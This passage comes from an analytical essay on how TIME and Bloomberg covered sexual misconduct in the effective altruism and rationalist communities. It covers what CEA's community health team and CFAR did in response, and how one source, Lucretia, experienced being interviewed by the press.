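Some women on the Forum dismissed the distinction. One wrote that high-status men in both communities had exploited her, and that she had seen the ideal of saving the world used to manipulate people. None of this had happened in the Bay Area. She blamed "rotten toxic institutions" more than she blamed a few bad individuals, and wanted commenters to give their gender and background so that readers could adjust for bias. Another woman, who had been an effective altruist as a teenager, objected that the discussion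 was only about who governed what, and said the ideas the two movements shared also needed examining.

A month earlier, Julia Wise of CEA had raised with TIME the difficulty of telling a community problem from "a Bay Area problem or sex problem or something else." Some complaints, for example, concerned a man who had attended one event years before and was barely involved.

Which groups belong to which community matters to someone deciding where to take a complaint. Pang, who praised CEA's handling of her case, wrote that she would have reported everything far sooner if she had had more options, or if it had been clear which groups were effective altruist, which were rationalist and which were merely adjacent. Gopalakrishnan ran into the same confusion. She had heard that the mediator in Alter's article had also handled sexual assault cases for CFAR, and she asked CEA's community health team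 how many and why. The team said it knew nothing about CFAR's processes and suggested she ask CFAR.

Both answers in that exchange were fair, since CEA doesn't run CFAR. But much of the quarrel was about which movement deserved the blame, and settling that would not have given Pang or Gopalakrishnan anyone to talk to. It would have helped them more if each organisation had said publicly which complaints it would handle and who would handle the rest.

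### What organisations did

Alter's article drew a detailed answer from CEA's community health team, which went through it case by case on the EA Forum:

- The team had contacted Gopalakrishnan after her post to ask if she wanted to share details.
- It had known of concerns about the man from the San Francisco house for about a year and had already decided to keep him out of future CEA events. It had offered his accuser help.
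- It had never referred anyone to the mediator.
- It did not recognise the accounts of students whom older men drew into polyamorous relationships.
- It expected to say more within about a week on a case in which a woman flew to Britain for a job interview and discovered that she was to stay in the home of the influential man who had arranged it. She told TIME that when she arrived he said he needed to masturbate before seeing her.

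Nearly every action on this list happened before Alter published her article. The article got CEA to disclose what it had done, which is useful in a community where bans are usually private, but there is much less evidence that it changed what CEA did.

The project on women's experiences began in December 2022, before either magazine published, though it can look like a response to Alter's article because Catherine announced it less than two weeks afterward, on 14 February 2023. At that point, she and her colleagues were still gathering information CEA already had, such as conference feedback forms and past complaints. She was equally open to finding that things were "really bad", that they were not, or that little could be done.

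CEA also banned the man Pang accuses. In a fuller version of her comment on Bloomberg's article, she wrote that he was now banned and that other reports about him had come in a few weeks earlier. Those reports therefore came roughly between the TIME and Bloomberg articles. The publicity around TIME's article may have encouraged people to come forward, though Pang didn't say so. The ban isn't in Huet's article.

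Institutional changes caused by Bloomberg's article itself are hard to find, and neither forum's discussion of it mentions a new ban, inquiry or rule adopted in response. CFAR had already dissolved its committee and banned Dill in 2018. When readers of Huet's article argued about whether an outside firm should investigate sexual misconduct in effective altruism, the community health team said several inquiries were already under way, some of which it had not fully planned.

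One likely reason is that Alter wrote about a movement with a central body whose staff she could interview. Wise, who oversees complaints at CEA, told Alter she had received roughly 20 complaints a year for seven years. Alter also quoted a post in which Wise described trying to act against bad behaviour without unfairly harming reputations, and giving people "a second or third chance". After a national magazine published this, CEA had to explain itself. Huet wrote mainly about a scene of private houses and friendships, where nobody was responsible for responding to her.

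### A source's view of the press

Months later, one of the women who had spoken to Alter described on the EA Forum what being a source was like. The woman, an AI researcher using the pseudonym Lucretia, promised to tell her story "without media distortions". She complained mostly that readers assumed she had shaped the article. She had not chosen its message, whom it named or what the other women said.

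She thought Alter's intentions were good and found talking to her cathartic. She wrote that their conversations were a friendlier space for a woman than the EA Forum, and that if a magazine journalist is your safe space, "there is a problem". Her earlier attempts to improve the culture had met with indifference, stonewalling or retaliation. Many effective altruists had read the article as an attack on their movement, but she believed most of the survivors had seen it as a stand against particular men.

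Lucretia did not entirely accept TIME's framing, and whether it was all "an EA problem" had never been the point for her. She described her experience as that of a "woman in AI" more than a "woman in EA", though she noted that effective altruism was the most powerful subculture in her part of AI. By that description, her story would have suited Huet's article at least as well as Alter's. She also did not object to responsible polyamory, which other women in Alter's article blamed.

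She also objected to words like "accuser" and "allegation" in news reporting. She argued that they make a woman who describes a crime sound like the aggressor, and she would replace them with "witness" and "report". "Report" would often work just as well, but "witness" implies that the event took place. That is usually what is in dispute, so a newspaper that used the word could be taking sides before it had checked the facts.

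Her most practical criticism was about whom TIME named. Readers had asked why it named the mediator and none of the accused men. Lucretia explained that publicly accusing a man of sexual abuse carries a serious legal risk, and that the women also feared retaliation from men who still had power. Nobody had accused the mediator of a crime. Lucretia thought the mediation had harmed some women, but she also called the mediator a "fall guy" and said people were still afraid to name worse enablers and worse men.
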